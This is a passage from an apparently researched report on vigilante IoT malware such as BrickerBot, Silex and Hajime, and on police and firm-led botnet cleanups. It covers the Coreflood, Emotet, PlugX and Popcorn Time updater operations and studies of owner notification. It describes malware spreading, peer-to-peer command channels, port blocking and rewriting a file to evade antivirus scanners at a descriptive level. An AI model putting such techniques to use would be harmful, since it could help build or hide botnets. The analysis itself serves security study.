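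| Cloudflare, November 2017 | A "dramatic reduction" in simple floods | Cloudflare thought its own change of policy might be part of the reason |
| Akamai, third quarter of 2017 | All attacks up 8% on the previous quarter | The decline had stopped while BrickerBot was still running |

In April, Janit0r told reporters that he was "by no means claiming credit" for Mirai's weakness in the first quarter, but in December he cited the fall in attacks over the same quarter as concrete justification for his work.

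Any of several other changes during 2017 could have reduced the attacks without BrickerBot. The police arrested people who ran flooding attacks, and Nixon called the arrests a good start. She also described devices that were still infected but had nobody to instruct them after the first Mirai's control centre went down. Hajime was blocking ports on some of the same kinds of device.

A better test was possible because janit0r attacked one region at a time. By his account, he turned to Asian and Pacific networks in late July and to Latin America on 9 August. A researcher with regular internet scans could have compared the number of exposed devices in each region before and after those dates, using regions janit0r had not yet reached as a control. None of the reports janit0r cited made that comparison.

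BrickerBot may even have helped Mirai in some places. Nixon explained that Mirai often shuts down the Telnet service on devices it infects, which keeps rival malware out. Restarting a device turns Telnet back on and exposes the device to infection again. BrickerBot restarted or reset many of the devices it could not brick, so those whose owners had kept the factory password might have been easier to infect afterwards.

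Whatever its short-term effect, BrickerBot did not end the supply of weak devices. *Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers* (2020), a honeypot study, recorded 101,443 internet addresses scanning with Mirai's signature. That count overstates the number of infected devices because their addresses change, as with Blaster, but the study's maps showed infected devices in homes around the world. Researchers at Akamai later found another botnet based on Mirai that had been active since at least December 2025. These findings are consistent with janit0r's description of his project as a temporary band-aid.

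BrickerBot's author gave two reasons for stopping. One was danger to himself, and the other, in an e-mail quoted in SC Media's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations*, was that the project had been "a technical success" but might be making the public take the threat less seriously. In other words, he feared that quietly removing weak devices had reduced the pressure to replace them.

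### Silex

In June 2019 Larry Cashdollar, a researcher at Akamai, found another bricking program, Silex, on a honeypot he ran at home. Cashdollar (2019), in *SIRT Advisory*, describes a cruder tool than BrickerBot. Janit0r had written separate commands for many kinds of device, whereas Silex attacked any Linux or similar system with a factory login, which would include servers.

Bitdefender's *Silex malware wrecks 2000 IoT devices* reports that the number of wrecked devices rose from 350 to 2,000 in one hour. Cashdollar told O'Donnell of the news site Threatpost that the total peaked at about 4,000. Silex's author then shut down the control server. A copy that Cashdollar had run on a spare computer hung when it could not reach the server, so the shutdown stopped new attacks.

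Silex's author claimed to be a 14-year-old boy in Europe, and accounts of his motive differ. INCIBE's *New Silex malware blocks IoT devices* (2019), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that Silex began as a joke. But he told Cashdollar that he wanted to remove the devices other young hackers used for botnets because he was sick of them. Trend Micro's *Silex Malware Bricks IoT Devices with Weak Passwords* reports that the program carried a note with a similar explanation, and that he had already written a botnet program based on Mirai. He may therefore have been attacking his rivals as much as protecting the public. These accounts mention no demands on manufacturers or providers, which had been central to janit0r's campaign.

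Silex's author probably borrowed code from BrickerBot as well as the idea. The Silex commands that Cashdollar published include a fragment with a scrambled variable name in the style of janit0r's released file. Bontchev had warned that others would adapt a well-meant program for their own purposes, and LevelBlue had expected botnet authors to reuse BrickerBot's methods.

The attack on Cashdollar's honeypot came from a rented server in Iran, and somebody attributed Silex to Iranian hackers. Cashdollar said this frightened the boy, who had already grown nervous about the attention and decided to quit.

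## Hajime: measurements of a worm that shuts the door behind it

Hajime broke into the same kinds of camera and router as BrickerBot but left them working. Once inside a device, it blocked ports that other malware used and began searching for more devices. Researchers know Hajime's size far better than BrickerBot's, because the way its copies receive instructions lets outsiders count them. They know much less about its anonymous author.

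### Mirai's rival

Mirai made this kind of botnet famous. In 2016 its operators used captured devices to flood the journalist Brian Krebs's website with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, and Dyn, a company that helps computers look up internet names, with 1.2 terabits a second. Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September.

Researchers at the firm Rapidity Networks then set up honeypots to catch a live copy of Mirai. On 5 October a honeypot recorded a worm that behaved much like Mirai but turned out to be different and more sophisticated. In *Hajime*, Edwards and Profetis (2016) named it after the Japanese word for "beginning" because Mirai means "future". A date stamp in its built-in settings suggests that its author launched it around 26 September, a few days before Mirai's code became public, so Edwards and Profetis thought it unlikely to contain any of that code. Trend Micro's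 *Uncleanable and Unkillable* also treats the two as separate programs, but Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, describe Hajime as a descendant of Mirai.

Whatever their ancestry, the two worms wanted the same devices. Radware found that Hajime tried Mirai's 61 factory passwords plus two more.

### Orders through a file-sharing network

A copy of Hajime tries internet addresses at random and guesses passwords wherever Telnet answers. After logging in, it checks which type of processor the device has and types in a tiny program, which was 484 bytes long in the copy that Edwards and Profetis analysed. This program connects back to the attacking device and downloads the main one. Hajime then runs as a core module, which handles communication and updates, and an attack module, which looks for more devices to infect. The early core module deleted its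 own file and took the name of the ordinary Telnet service, so an owner who listed the running programs would probably have noticed nothing.

Mirai's bots took orders from a central server, which the authorities or a hosting company can shut down. Hajime instead uses the directory of BitTorrent, a public file-sharing system. The directory's list of who has which file is spread across the participating computers, with no central server, and anybody can look up a file by its identifying number. Each day, Hajime's copies calculate that number from the file's name and the date, so they all look up the same one. The directory returns the addresses of other infected devices that hold the file.

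Each copy looks up a configuration file at midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The file lists the newest version of each module, and the copy downloads any it lacks from other infected devices. The copy accepts only files with a valid digital signature, which it checks against a public key stored in the program, so only the holder of the matching private key can issue updates.

The first version had no such protection. Its files had space for what looked like a signature, but Edwards and Profetis found no code that checked it. Anyone who had worked out the file format might have been able to send their own program to the whole botnet, the kind of misuse Bontchev had feared. The worm's author soon fixed the bugs the two researchers described. Symantec complained in 2017 that the researchers' report had served as "free quality assurance" for the worm. The worm's author also adopted the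 name the researchers had given it.

After infecting a device, Hajime blocks ports 23, 5358, 5555 and 7547. The first two are used for Telnet. Internet providers use port 7547, and on some devices port 5555, to manage customers' modems remotely, and Mirai had begun attacking modems through this service in November 2016. Hajime does not install a patch. Symantec explains that updating these devices on a large scale is extremely difficult because each model has its own procedure, and some require someone to be physically present. Blocking port 7547 may even hinder a lasting repair, since it could lock out a provider that uses the port to manage the modem.

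About every ten minutes, Hajime also displays a message on the device's internal text screen, which few camera owners would open. It begins, "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker who looks for weaknesses to fix them. The writer, who signs as "Hajime Author", adds that important messages will carry a signature and that contact is closed.

### Counting keys instead of addresses

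The most thorough measurements come from Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019). From 26 January to 31 May 2018, they calculated the same identifying numbers as Hajime's copies and used them to look up in the BitTorrent directory which devices had the files. They repeated the lookup every 16 minutes, because the directory drops an address after 32 minutes. They also looked up the numbers for the two days before and after the current date, since many devices have the wrong time. They announced that they had the files themselves and recorded which devices tried to download them, without sending anything. They also contacted each bot, exchanged encryption keys with it and closed the connection.

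Hajime's use of keys made the count much more reliable. Its core module creates a public key when it starts and gives it to any device that connects. Internet addresses are a poor substitute because they change and many customers may share one. In South Korea, 361,946 keys appeared at only 11,538 addresses. In Brazil, over ten days in March, 765,729 keys appeared at more than a million addresses.

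A key lasts only as long as the core module keeps running. A device gets a new key when it restarts and catches Hajime again, or when it installs a new core module. The researchers collected 10,536,174 keys in four months, or about 84,000 a day, although only about 40,000 bots were usually active at once. If the same 40,000 devices produced all the keys, each one changed its key about twice a day. Updates explain little of this, because the 13 new core modules that Hajime's author issued during the study would account for only about 1.2 million keys, even if each had reached every bot at the botnet's largest size.

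The total therefore greatly overstates the number of devices. A better measure of the botnet's size is the number of keys the researchers could reach within the same 20 minutes, since few devices would change keys in that time. This count may be slightly low because it leaves out any bot that didn't answer.

By this measure Hajime had about 40,000 bots until late March. On 24 March its author released an attack module containing Chimay-Red, a leaked CIA method of breaking into MikroTik routers. Most bots downloaded it at midnight. The average number of active bots rose from 42,674 in the last hour of that day to 71,026 in the next hour, and the count reached 93,467 a day later.

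On 8 May the author added an attack on fibre-optic home routers, using flaws that other researchers had made public ten days earlier. The botnet peaked at 95,746 bots 31 hours later. By 31 May the average had fallen back to 42,042 bots.

Earlier estimates of Hajime's size varied widely. The 2017 article *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet*, on the security firm Kaspersky's site Securelist, gives two totals that differ by a factor of almost 19.

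| Source | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Profetis | October 2016 | Devices, estimated from the number of attacks on honeypots | 130,000 to 185,000 |
| Securelist | 2017 | Addresses that the directory listed as holding the configuration file | 15,888 |
| Securelist | 2017 | Addresses that requested the configuration file | 297,499 |
| Herwig and colleagues | January to May 2018 | All addresses over four months | 5,404,045 |
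| Herwig and colleagues | January to May 2018 | All keys over four months | 10,536,174 |
| Herwig and colleagues | January to May 2018 | Keys reached within the same 20 minutes | About 40,000, with a peak of 95,746 |

Herwig and colleagues also studied Hajime's earlier activity through queries that its failed attacks caused at the root servers, the 13 services at the top of the internet's naming system. One of Hajime's attacks targeted the setting that tells a modem which server to ask for the time. Hajime sent a command to download the worm in place of the server's name, and a vulnerable modem ran the command. A modem without the flaw tried to look up the command as a name. Since no such name existed, the query ended up at a root server.

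The researchers' 20% sample of the queries that reached one of these services contained 125 million failed attacks between November 2016 and April 2018, all on devices without the flaw. Hajime made 96.6% of them and Mirai 3.3%. The sample covers roughly one in 65 of all root queries, so the true total was probably in the billions. The figures cover only one of several ways that each worm got into devices, so they do not show that Hajime was outcompeting Mirai in general.

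### After a restart

The median bot lifetime was about five hours, measured from the first to the last time the researchers saw a bot's key. In a quiet period in March, 18.3% of bots lasted longer than a day, compared with 23.7% in a similar period in April.

Herwig and colleagues suggest that people often restart these devices and that Hajime then infects them again, but they could not confirm this from outside. Earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones. If restarts explained the short lifetimes, bots in the United States should have lasted longer than those in India or Brazil, but they generally lasted less time. The researchers also could not have told a device that the worm had crashed from one that its owner had switched off.

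Hajime's blocking, like Mirai, exists only in working memory, so a restart clears it. Hajime may soon reinfect the device, since in October 2016 each of Rapidity's honeypots received 70 to 100 Hajime attacks a day, or one every 14 to 21 minutes.

Another worm may infect a restarted device first, however. If both worms search equally fast and can enter the device, Hajime's chance of infecting it first equals its share of the searching machines, as in the simplest of Yamaguchi's simulations. Mirai had declined to about 100,000 bots in 2017, according to a study that Herwig and colleagues cite. Against that many, 40,000 Hajime bots would be first about 29% of the time, though this is only an illustration because the two figures come from different years. Symantec compares the cycle to the film *Groundhog Day*, with a device belonging to Mirai one day and Hajime the next until somebody updates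 its software.

This makes it hard for Hajime's author to shut the worm down without leaving devices unprotected. Welchia's patches could outlast the worm, but if every copy of Hajime deleted itself, the protection would disappear at the next restart, if not before.

Hajime's author tried to make the worm survive restarts. According to Herwig and colleagues, a core module released on 26 March 2018 added this ability for the processor type found in about three quarters of the bots. But Böck and colleagues state that Hajime cannot survive a restart and relies on reinfecting devices. The author may have withdrawn the feature. If it worked, it would have extended the protection, but owners would have lost their easiest way to remove the worm, which was to restart the device.

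Hajime also left open some of the ports it used to infect devices. By May 2018 it was getting into MikroTik routers through any of ten ports, fibre-optic routers through port 80 and some cameras through port 81. Herwig and colleagues list only the original four ports as blocked. Other malware exploiting the same flaws could therefore have infected a device while Hajime was still running on it. Mozi, a criminal botnet first reported in 2019, uses the same two flaws in fibre-optic routers as Hajime.

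### Trusting an anonymous operator

Hajime's record is the best evidence that its author meant well. Herwig and colleagues reported no attack by Hajime in any of their data, and it had no attack code beyond what it needed to spread. Edwards and Profetis had expected the author to sell attacks once the botnet was large enough. *P2P Botnets*, a 2022 review by 360 Netlab, a Chinese security company's research team, still describes spreading as Hajime's main function. A criminal would have had little reason to maintain tens of thousands of devices for six years without using them.

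The researchers would have noticed a large flood of traffic but might have missed quieter uses. The operator can open a command prompt on any infected device, which would be enough to spy on a home network or route traffic through it. Edwards and Profetis listed eavesdropping and theft of financial information among the possible uses of such a botnet.

The operator can also change what Hajime does. Herwig and colleagues found that almost every bot switched to a new core module soon after its release, usually at the next midnight. This overcomes Bontchev's objection that a virus writer can't easily replace every copy to fix a bug, but it also means that Hajime's author, or anybody who obtained the private key, could turn the botnet into a weapon within about a day. The signature on the white-hat message is good evidence that it came from the person who controls the worm, but it can't show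 that the person is telling the truth or will behave the same way next year.

In 2017 researchers briefly suspected that the key had leaked. 360 Netlab's *Is Hajime botnet dead?* describes a configuration file from 29 August that had a valid signature but lacked the usual white-hat message. It also contained settings for the processors used in ordinary PCs. The team considered whether the key had been stolen, but thought it more likely that the author was preparing to move on to PCs. Edwards and Profetis had already seen a module for PC processors on Hajime's list in October 2016, which makes a stolen key somewhat less likely but doesn't explain the missing message.

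Outsiders, including the owners of damaged cameras, cannot hold Hajime's operator to account, because the clues to that person's identity suggest only a location. The timestamps on the author's files fell mostly between 15:00 and 23:00 UTC, which suggested to Edwards and Profetis that the person lived in Europe. Herwig and colleagues guessed the Netherlands, because the first recorded attack of one kind came from a Dutch address and because Hajime avoids three ranges of addresses that all include the same Dutch provider.

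Blocking ports is weak evidence of good intentions, because criminals also shut out rivals, as Nixon described Mirai doing. Böck and colleagues describe earlier research which found that Mirai variants survived competition partly by closing ports that others left open. The security firm Hive Pro reports that a botnet called Masjesu finds and shuts down programs belonging to Mirai and another rival, Gafgyt.

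### Linux.Wifatch

Linux.Wifatch, which security researchers observed in 2014 and 2015, was an earlier attempt to protect such devices. Symantec says Wifatch's creators, who called themselves the White Team, tried to secure devices in much the same way as Hajime. As with Hajime, the changes typically lasted only until the next restart.

The White Team published Wifatch's source code and explained why it wrote the worm. To learn what Hajime does, researchers have to take apart captured copies and repeat the work whenever its author issues an update. Publishing a worm's code makes it easier to check, and independent readers may find mistakes in it. It can also help criminals, as the many variants of Mirai show. Even with published code, a device's owner would have to confirm that the copy on the device matches it and trust the worm's developers not to send the device something different later.

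### Infections prevented

Hajime's keys give a good count of the devices it holds at one time, but they do not show what would have happened to those devices without it. Some would have joined Mirai, and others might have stayed clean or caught less harmful malware. Hajime entered many MikroTik routers through Chimay-Red, so those routers may never have been vulnerable to a worm that only guessed passwords.

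Böck and colleagues tracked Hajime and Mozi together for more than eight months and found that only 0.8% of the infected addresses overlapped. They attribute the small overlap to differences in the botnets' targets. Hajime had 10 ways into devices and Mozi had 15, but they shared only four, and the two botnets concentrated on different regions. Successful blocking could also produce a small overlap, but if Böck and colleagues are right, Hajime was protecting few devices that Mozi would otherwise have taken.

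The sudden growth in March 2018 offered a better opportunity to test this. If someone had counted other malware on MikroTik routers that week, a sharp fall as Hajime arrived would have been good evidence that it was displacing rivals. But Herwig and colleagues were measuring Hajime, and they compared it with Mirai only for the modem attack that used the time-server setting.

### Recent sightings

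Hajime stayed active after news coverage of it faded. Infections were rising in 2017, according to 360 Netlab's data, even as the team asked whether the botnet was dead. The team's 2022 review found Hajime still active between August and October, with more daily activity than Mozi. Iran was the most affected country. Hajime was smaller than the Pink botnet, which had about 20,000 active addresses a day that September.

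The latest published evidence of Hajime comes from two 2023 papers. Böck and colleagues' results for Hajime's size and location agree with those of 360 Netlab. *HoneyIoT* describes a new kind of honeypot that collected 780 malware samples, of which 57 were Hajime and 362 were Mirai.

Hajime may still be active despite the absence of later reports. No published analysis describes a built-in end date, and copies can spread without new instructions from the author. 360 Netlab noted that Mozi kept going after the authorities caught its author. Taking Hajime down from outside would also be difficult. Herwig and colleagues considered several ways to cut its copies off from the BitTorrent directory, but each would have harmed BitTorrent's ordinary users or failed to stop the worm.

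Hajime did not put an end to Mirai. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) summarises a report by the threat trackers Pulsedive and Spamhaus, which counted more than 21,000 active botnet control servers worldwide in the second half of 2025, up 24%, with Mirai's descendants at the centre of the increase. Criminals have also adopted the type of directory that makes Hajime hard to shut down. Rutgers' *DHTs, Botnets, and KadNap* describes a botnet of about 14,000 devices, first detected in August 2025, whose bots look up the address of their control server in a directory spread across the infected devices.

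## Repair without a worm: court orders, abandoned addresses and notices to owners

Hajime's operator can send new software to almost every infected device within about a day. Police forces and security firms have used the same power over other people's botnets, usually by capturing the command channel, which lets them send a repair that does not spread.

### Coreflood: a stop command, then consent

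Coreflood stole passwords and banking details from Windows computers. In April 2011 the US Justice Department and the FBI obtained a court order that let them replace Coreflood's control servers with their own. Infected computers regularly checked in for instructions, and the substitute servers answered those in the United States with a command, already built into Coreflood, that made the program stop running.

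The command stopped Coreflood but did not remove it, so the server had to send the command again each time the computer restarted. While stopped, Coreflood could not steal anything or download a newer version of itself, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up. Check-ins from US computers fell from nearly 800,000 to fewer than 100,000 in a little over a week. Fewer computers were cleaned than that drop suggests, because a stopped copy also stops checking in.

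Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody could be sure what a command would do on other people's computers. The FBI next sent a command to uninstall Coreflood, but only to computers whose owners had agreed in writing. By June it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 organisations, none of which reported an adverse effect.

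These 24 reports are unusually good evidence about harm because the owners knew who had changed their computers, when they did it, and whom to tell if something broke.

### Uninstalling malware through its own channel

Later operations removed the malware without asking each owner first. In July 2019 the French gendarmerie and the antivirus company Avast took over the control server of Retadup, a worm that mostly used Windows computers to mine cryptocurrency. Avast had found a flaw in Retadup's communication with its server that let the server send a reply making each copy destroy itself. Avast counted more than 850,000 infections removed this way. It also reported that over 85% of the victims had no antivirus program other than the one supplied with Windows, so the operation reached many of the neglected computers that supporters of counter-worms worry about.

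In January 2021 police in several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware, and used them to distribute a replacement for its main file. The replacement connected only to police servers and contained an uninstall date of 25 April. The German federal police said the delay was needed so that investigators could identify infected systems and owners could clean up thoroughly. In *Cleaning up after Emotet* (2021), the security firm Malwarebytes analyzed the file and found that it would delete Emotet's Windows service and startup entry, then stop, without removing anything else Emotet had brought in.

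The FBI did much the same to Qakbot, another delivery botnet, in August 2023. It redirected Qakbot's traffic through its own servers and had infected computers download an uninstaller. According to the Justice Department, the FBI identified more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide, including over 200,000 in the United States, but it may not have cleaned all of them.

The Emotet botnet reappeared in November 2021 with help from machines infected with other malware, and researchers saw new Qakbot campaigns in December 2023. Both had spread mainly by e-mail, so uninstalling them could not stop someone from opening another malicious attachment.

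The operators of one version of PlugX had abandoned it, but it kept copying itself onto USB drives and contacting a single fixed IP address. In September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia obtained that address for seven dollars. *Unplugging PlugX* (2024) reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 different IP addresses then contacted it every day. Sekoia could have sent PlugX's built-in self-delete command to all the infected computers that made contact. Because the computers were not its own, it left the decision to national authorities and offered each country a way to select the machines located there.

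France was the first country to start removing PlugX, in July 2024, and others joined. The FBI ran a separate operation under nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the Justice Department announced in January 2025 that it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. Neither operation could clean USB drives that weren't plugged in, so an infected drive could spread PlugX again.

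### Web shells and routers

The FBI's work on Microsoft Exchange, a mail server program, was much narrower. Early in 2021 attackers used undisclosed flaws in Exchange to leave web shells, small files that let them run commands on the server from anywhere. Microsoft published patches on 2 March. Owners removed the shells from thousands of servers over the following weeks, but hundreds of servers still had them. In April the FBI sent commands through those shells to delete them, identifying each file by its exact location.

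The Justice Department said the FBI had not patched the servers or looked for other malware, so an unpatched server was as vulnerable as it had been in January. CERT/CC had found the same gap in the Cheese worm twenty years earlier, but the FBI also tried to contact every owner.

Notices on their own had mixed results with routers and firewalls. In February 2022 British and US agencies published a warning about Cyclops Blink, malware that Russian military intelligence had put on WatchGuard firewalls, and the manufacturer released tools for finding and removing it. By mid-March most of the compromised devices were still infected. The FBI then removed the malware from the devices that controlled the others and closed the ports the attackers used to manage them. It did not touch the thousands of other infected devices, which lost contact with the attackers but kept the malware.

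In the winter of 2023–24, the FBI removed KV Botnet, which Chinese state hackers had used to hide their traffic, from hundreds of US routers, mostly Cisco and Netgear models too old for security updates. It also blocked the routers from contacting the botnet's control devices. Restarting a router undid the block, and the Justice Department warned that the router would then be vulnerable again unless its owner took other precautions. In December, while the operation was still under way, researchers at the network company Lumen saw the botnet's operators trying to reinfect routers.

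The other concerned Ubiquiti routers whose owners had kept the factory password. Criminals had infected them with Moobot, a descendant of Mirai, and Russian military intelligence had then used the botnet for spying. The FBI used Moobot itself to delete the malicious files, and changed the firewall settings to block remote management. It did not change the password, so a factory reset would undo the firewall change and expose the router again unless the owner chose a new one. Trend Micro later reported that the criminals had moved some of the routers to new control servers.

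| Operation | Way in | Change made | Machines | Original weakness closed? | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Replacement control server | Stopped the malware; uninstalled it with consent | Hundreds of thousands stopped; about 19,000 uninstall commands | No | None from the 24 consenting organisations |
| Retadup, 2019 | Seized control server | Malware destroyed itself | More than 850,000 | No | None made public |
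| Emotet, 2021 | Seized control servers | Replacement file with an uninstall date | 1.6 million infected in the nine months before; number cleaned unpublished | No | None made public |
| Exchange web shells, 2021 | The web shells | Deleted the shells | Hundreds | No | None made public |
| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | Infected control devices | Removed malware and closed management ports | The control devices only | Partly | None made public |
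| Qakbot, 2023 | Redirected botnet traffic | Uninstalled the malware | Over 700,000 identified | No | None made public |
| KV Botnet, 2023–24 | The malware's own channel | Deleted malware and blocked control devices | Hundreds | Only until a restart | None, according to the Justice Department |
| Moobot, 2024 | The malware itself | Deleted files and blocked remote management | Hundreds or more | Blocked until a reset | None, according to the Justice Department |
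| Raptor Train, 2024 | Seized control servers | Disabled the malware | Botnet of more than 200,000 | No | None, according to the Justice Department |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Captured control address | Malware deleted itself | About 4,258 in the United States, more elsewhere | No | None, according to the Justice Department |
| TP-Link routers, 2026 | Commands to the routers | Restored the settings for looking up internet names | US part of a network of thousands | Blocked until a reset | None, according to the Justice Department |

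Raptor Train consisted of routers, cameras and storage devices that a Chinese company controlled. Its operators tried to stop the FBI by flooding the bureau's servers with traffic, but failed.

In the 2026 case, Russian military intelligence had changed the setting that tells a router where to look up internet names, which let it redirect people to fake login pages.

Hardly any of the operations fixed the weakness that had let the attacker in. They mainly took machines away from one operator for a while. The Justice Department said that the FBI had tested its commands before the KV Botnet, Moobot, Raptor Train and PlugX operations, and that none had affected the machines' legitimate functions. The department would itself have been responsible for any damage, but a large failure would have been hard to hide, because thousands of people would have lost their routers at once, as Sierra Tel's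 customers did.

### The man who changed MikroTik settings

The private operator whose work most resembled the FBI's router work was a Russian-speaking network administrator who gave his name as Alexey. Cimpanu (2018) described him in the ZDNet article *A mysterious grey-hat is patching people's outdated MikroTik routers*. A flaw in MikroTik's management software let outsiders read a router's stored passwords. MikroTik released a patch in April 2018, but by autumn criminals had taken over hundreds of thousands of unpatched routers, many of them to mine cryptocurrency through their users' web browsers.

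Alexey said that he had logged in to more than 100,000 of these routers and added firewall rules that blocked access from outside the local network. Contrary to the headline, he did not install the patch. In comments attached to the rules, he explained the flaw and gave the address of a chat channel where owners could ask questions.

About 50 people contacted him. A few thanked him, but most were angry. In these cases, this is the only direct evidence of how owners react to an uninvited repair, and it comes from perhaps one owner in 2,000. The people who contacted him may have been the angriest, and the rest may never have opened the settings page where he left his note.

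Nobody outside the project has confirmed the figure of 100,000. A researcher could have checked it by searching for routers that stopped answering from outside, but routers that their owners had updated or switched off would have looked the same. The rules could also have locked out a company that managed a branch office's router remotely. Cimpanu's article mentions no such case, but an administrator who lost access might not have known who was responsible.

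### Operation IXIM

Between November 2025 and March 2026, the Dutch security firm Eye Security sent a repair to far more computers than Alexey claimed. The computers were already requesting software, so the firm did not have to break in to any of them.

*Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how Eye Security found computers with Time4Popcorn, an abandoned copy of Popcorn Time, the free program for streaming pirated films. During a routine search of a client's network, the firm noticed that a program called Updater.exe on a laptop was trying to reach a web address that nobody had registered. The firm registered the address to see what else would connect, and received about 50 requests a second.

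The updater started with the computer, whether or not anyone still used the film program. It had full control of the machine, checked for new versions over an unencrypted connection and installed whatever it received without verifying the sender. Anyone who registered the right address could have installed ransomware, stolen passwords or built a botnet. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

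The requests carried more than 3.8 million different hardware identifiers over six months. Some Windows computers shared an identifier and some Macs' identifiers changed, so Eye Security lowered its estimate to between 2.5 and 3 million Windows computers and between 250,000 and 350,000 Macs. Most seemed to belong to home users, but a sample of the addresses included government, military and company networks. The firm warned that it was hard to draw conclusions from the sample.

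The program's developers had gone, so there would be no patch. After taking legal advice, Eye Security answered the requests with an update that only stopped the updater and prevented it from starting again. The firm says the update deleted no files and collected no data. It compared this to the Emotet operation, but acknowledged that Emotet's victims had never chosen to be infected, whereas these people had installed Popcorn Time themselves. It argued, however, that they had not chosen to leave a forgotten updater running for years.

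This repair was unusually safe. Disabling most Windows services might break something that depends on them, but this one only fetched updates, which no longer came. Eye Security also did not have to restart the computer or replace a file that the owner was using.

**Several antivirus scanners identified the update as malware.** They did so soon after the operation began, when somebody uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many scanners. The Hacker News observes that the label was fair, since the update disables a Windows service. Any scanner that blocked the update left the vulnerable updater running, so Eye Security rewrote the update until only one scanner still flagged it.

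Bontchev warned of this problem in 1994. Eye Security's solution is a little uncomfortable, because criminals also rewrite their programs until scanners stop detecting them. But a scanner's maker would have had no reason to trust the file unless the company explained what it was, and a public explanation would have alerted criminals to millions of exposed computers.

**Results.** By December 2025 Eye Security had updated more than a million systems, and traffic to its addresses had fallen by about 90%. By 1 March traffic had fallen by 98%, and the firm was sending about 5,000 updates a day. It stopped sending them because it decided that too few infected computers remained to interest a botnet operator. In total it had sent more than two million updates.

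These figures do not measure the same thing. A million is about a third of the estimated total of Windows computers and Macs, yet updating the first million or so removed nine tenths of the traffic. The computers people used every day probably sent most of the requests, and some of the computers counted over six months may have appeared only once or twice. Menow's *Un ancien Popcorn Time oublié sur votre PC* points out that two million downloads do not equal two million repaired computers. A computer whose antivirus program deleted the update might have requested it again.

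According to TechRadar's *This abandoned torrent app could have exposed millions of devices to cyberattack*, the last 2% of requests seem to come from Android devices. On Android, the program checks for updates only when someone opens it, and the user must approve the installation, so Eye Security could not make the change silently.

The film program stayed on the computers. SC Media's *Security firm disables vulnerable Popcorn Time updater* reports Eye Security's warning that the program is still insecure, because its components are outdated and its connections are unencrypted, and that users should uninstall it. But the update did close the hole that Eye Security had used, and the hole stayed closed after a restart. In that respect the update did better than nearly every operation in the table above.

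The update may not have been necessary. UA.News' *Researchers shut down Time4Popcorn over botnet creation risk* reports that the firm admitted its method raised ethical questions but said the only alternative was to do nothing. The firm could instead have kept the addresses registered and never answered the devices that contacted them. That would have kept the addresses out of criminals' hands without changing anybody's computer, and the Android devices are now protected in roughly this way. Eye Security transferred the address and 14 others to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that collects traffic from malware and passes on warnings.

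But someone has to keep renewing the addresses for as long as the computers contact them. Holding the addresses also doesn't stop an attacker on the same network, such as a café's wireless connection, from intercepting the unencrypted request and sending back a malicious program. Teusink (2026), in *CVE-2026-30612*, notes that Shadowserver holds most, but not all, of the update addresses. The update therefore did more than registration alone would have, but the difference was smaller than Eye Security's defence suggests.

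Niels Teusink, an Eye Security researcher, wrote that advisory in June 2026, three months after the updates ended. It gives owners the commands for disabling the updater and recommends removing the software, but it does not mention that Eye Security had already disabled the updater on many computers. The firm published its account of the operation on 22 October, the day of its talk at the Hack.lu conference in Luxembourg. Owners who noticed in January that a service had stopped would have had no explanation for nine months.

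### Telling owners about Heartbleed

A notice leaves the repair to the owner. In October 2010, Dutch police seized the servers of the Bredolab botnet and used them to open a warning page on infected computers. In May 2018, the FBI asked people worldwide to restart their home routers, because a restart would clear the most harmful parts of VPNFilter, malware that researchers had found on at least 500,000 devices. Neither campaign had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many owners acted because of the warnings.

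Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, including Nicholas Weaver, the critic of counter-worms, ran a comparison and reported it in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. It let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014 and received heavy press coverage.

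Three weeks later the researchers scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and looked up contact addresses for their networks. They randomly divided the contacts into two groups, e-mailing one immediately and the other, which served as a control, more than a week later.

In the eight days after the first e-mails, 39.5% of the notified group patched, against 26.8% of the control group. The notices raised the patching rate by nearly half, or about 13 extra repairs for every 100 contacts, but about 60 of every 100 had still not patched. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited their e-mails with all 39.5%.

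Weaver and his colleagues wrote to network operators about one of the internet's best-known flaws, and less famous problems got a weaker response. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested different messages and ways of delivering them for three other kinds of weakness. The best method was a detailed message sent directly to the owner's listed contact, which led an additional 11% of contacts to act compared with the control group. Most contacts did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only some of their machines, and repeated messages did not help.

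The sender and the wording can make a much larger difference. Maass and colleagues (2021) sent notices to the owners of German websites that had set up Google's visitor-counting service in a way that could break privacy law. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* reports that 56.6% of the notified owners corrected the setting, against 9.2% of a control group. The rate was 76.3% among owners who received a paper letter from a legal research group about their legal obligations, and 33.9% among those who received an e-mail from computer scientists about a privacy problem.

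The problem in that trial exposed owners to a fine, and they could fix it by changing a single setting. An owner whose camera is attacking somebody else has much less to lose, so the 76% probably would not carry over to botnets. The result still weakens the claim that owners never respond. Some owners were ignoring e-mails from strangers, as security advice normally recommends.

### Cutting off infected customers

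Internet providers can be more forceful because they control the connection. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Cetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European provider to follow 220 customers who had a device infected with Mirai. BrickerBot and Hajime targeted the same kind of device. The provider placed some of the customers in a "walled garden", a restricted connection in which the customer's browser shows a warning and cleaning instructions until the customer responds. It sent others only an e-mail and told a control group nothing.

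| What the provider did | Result |
|---|---|
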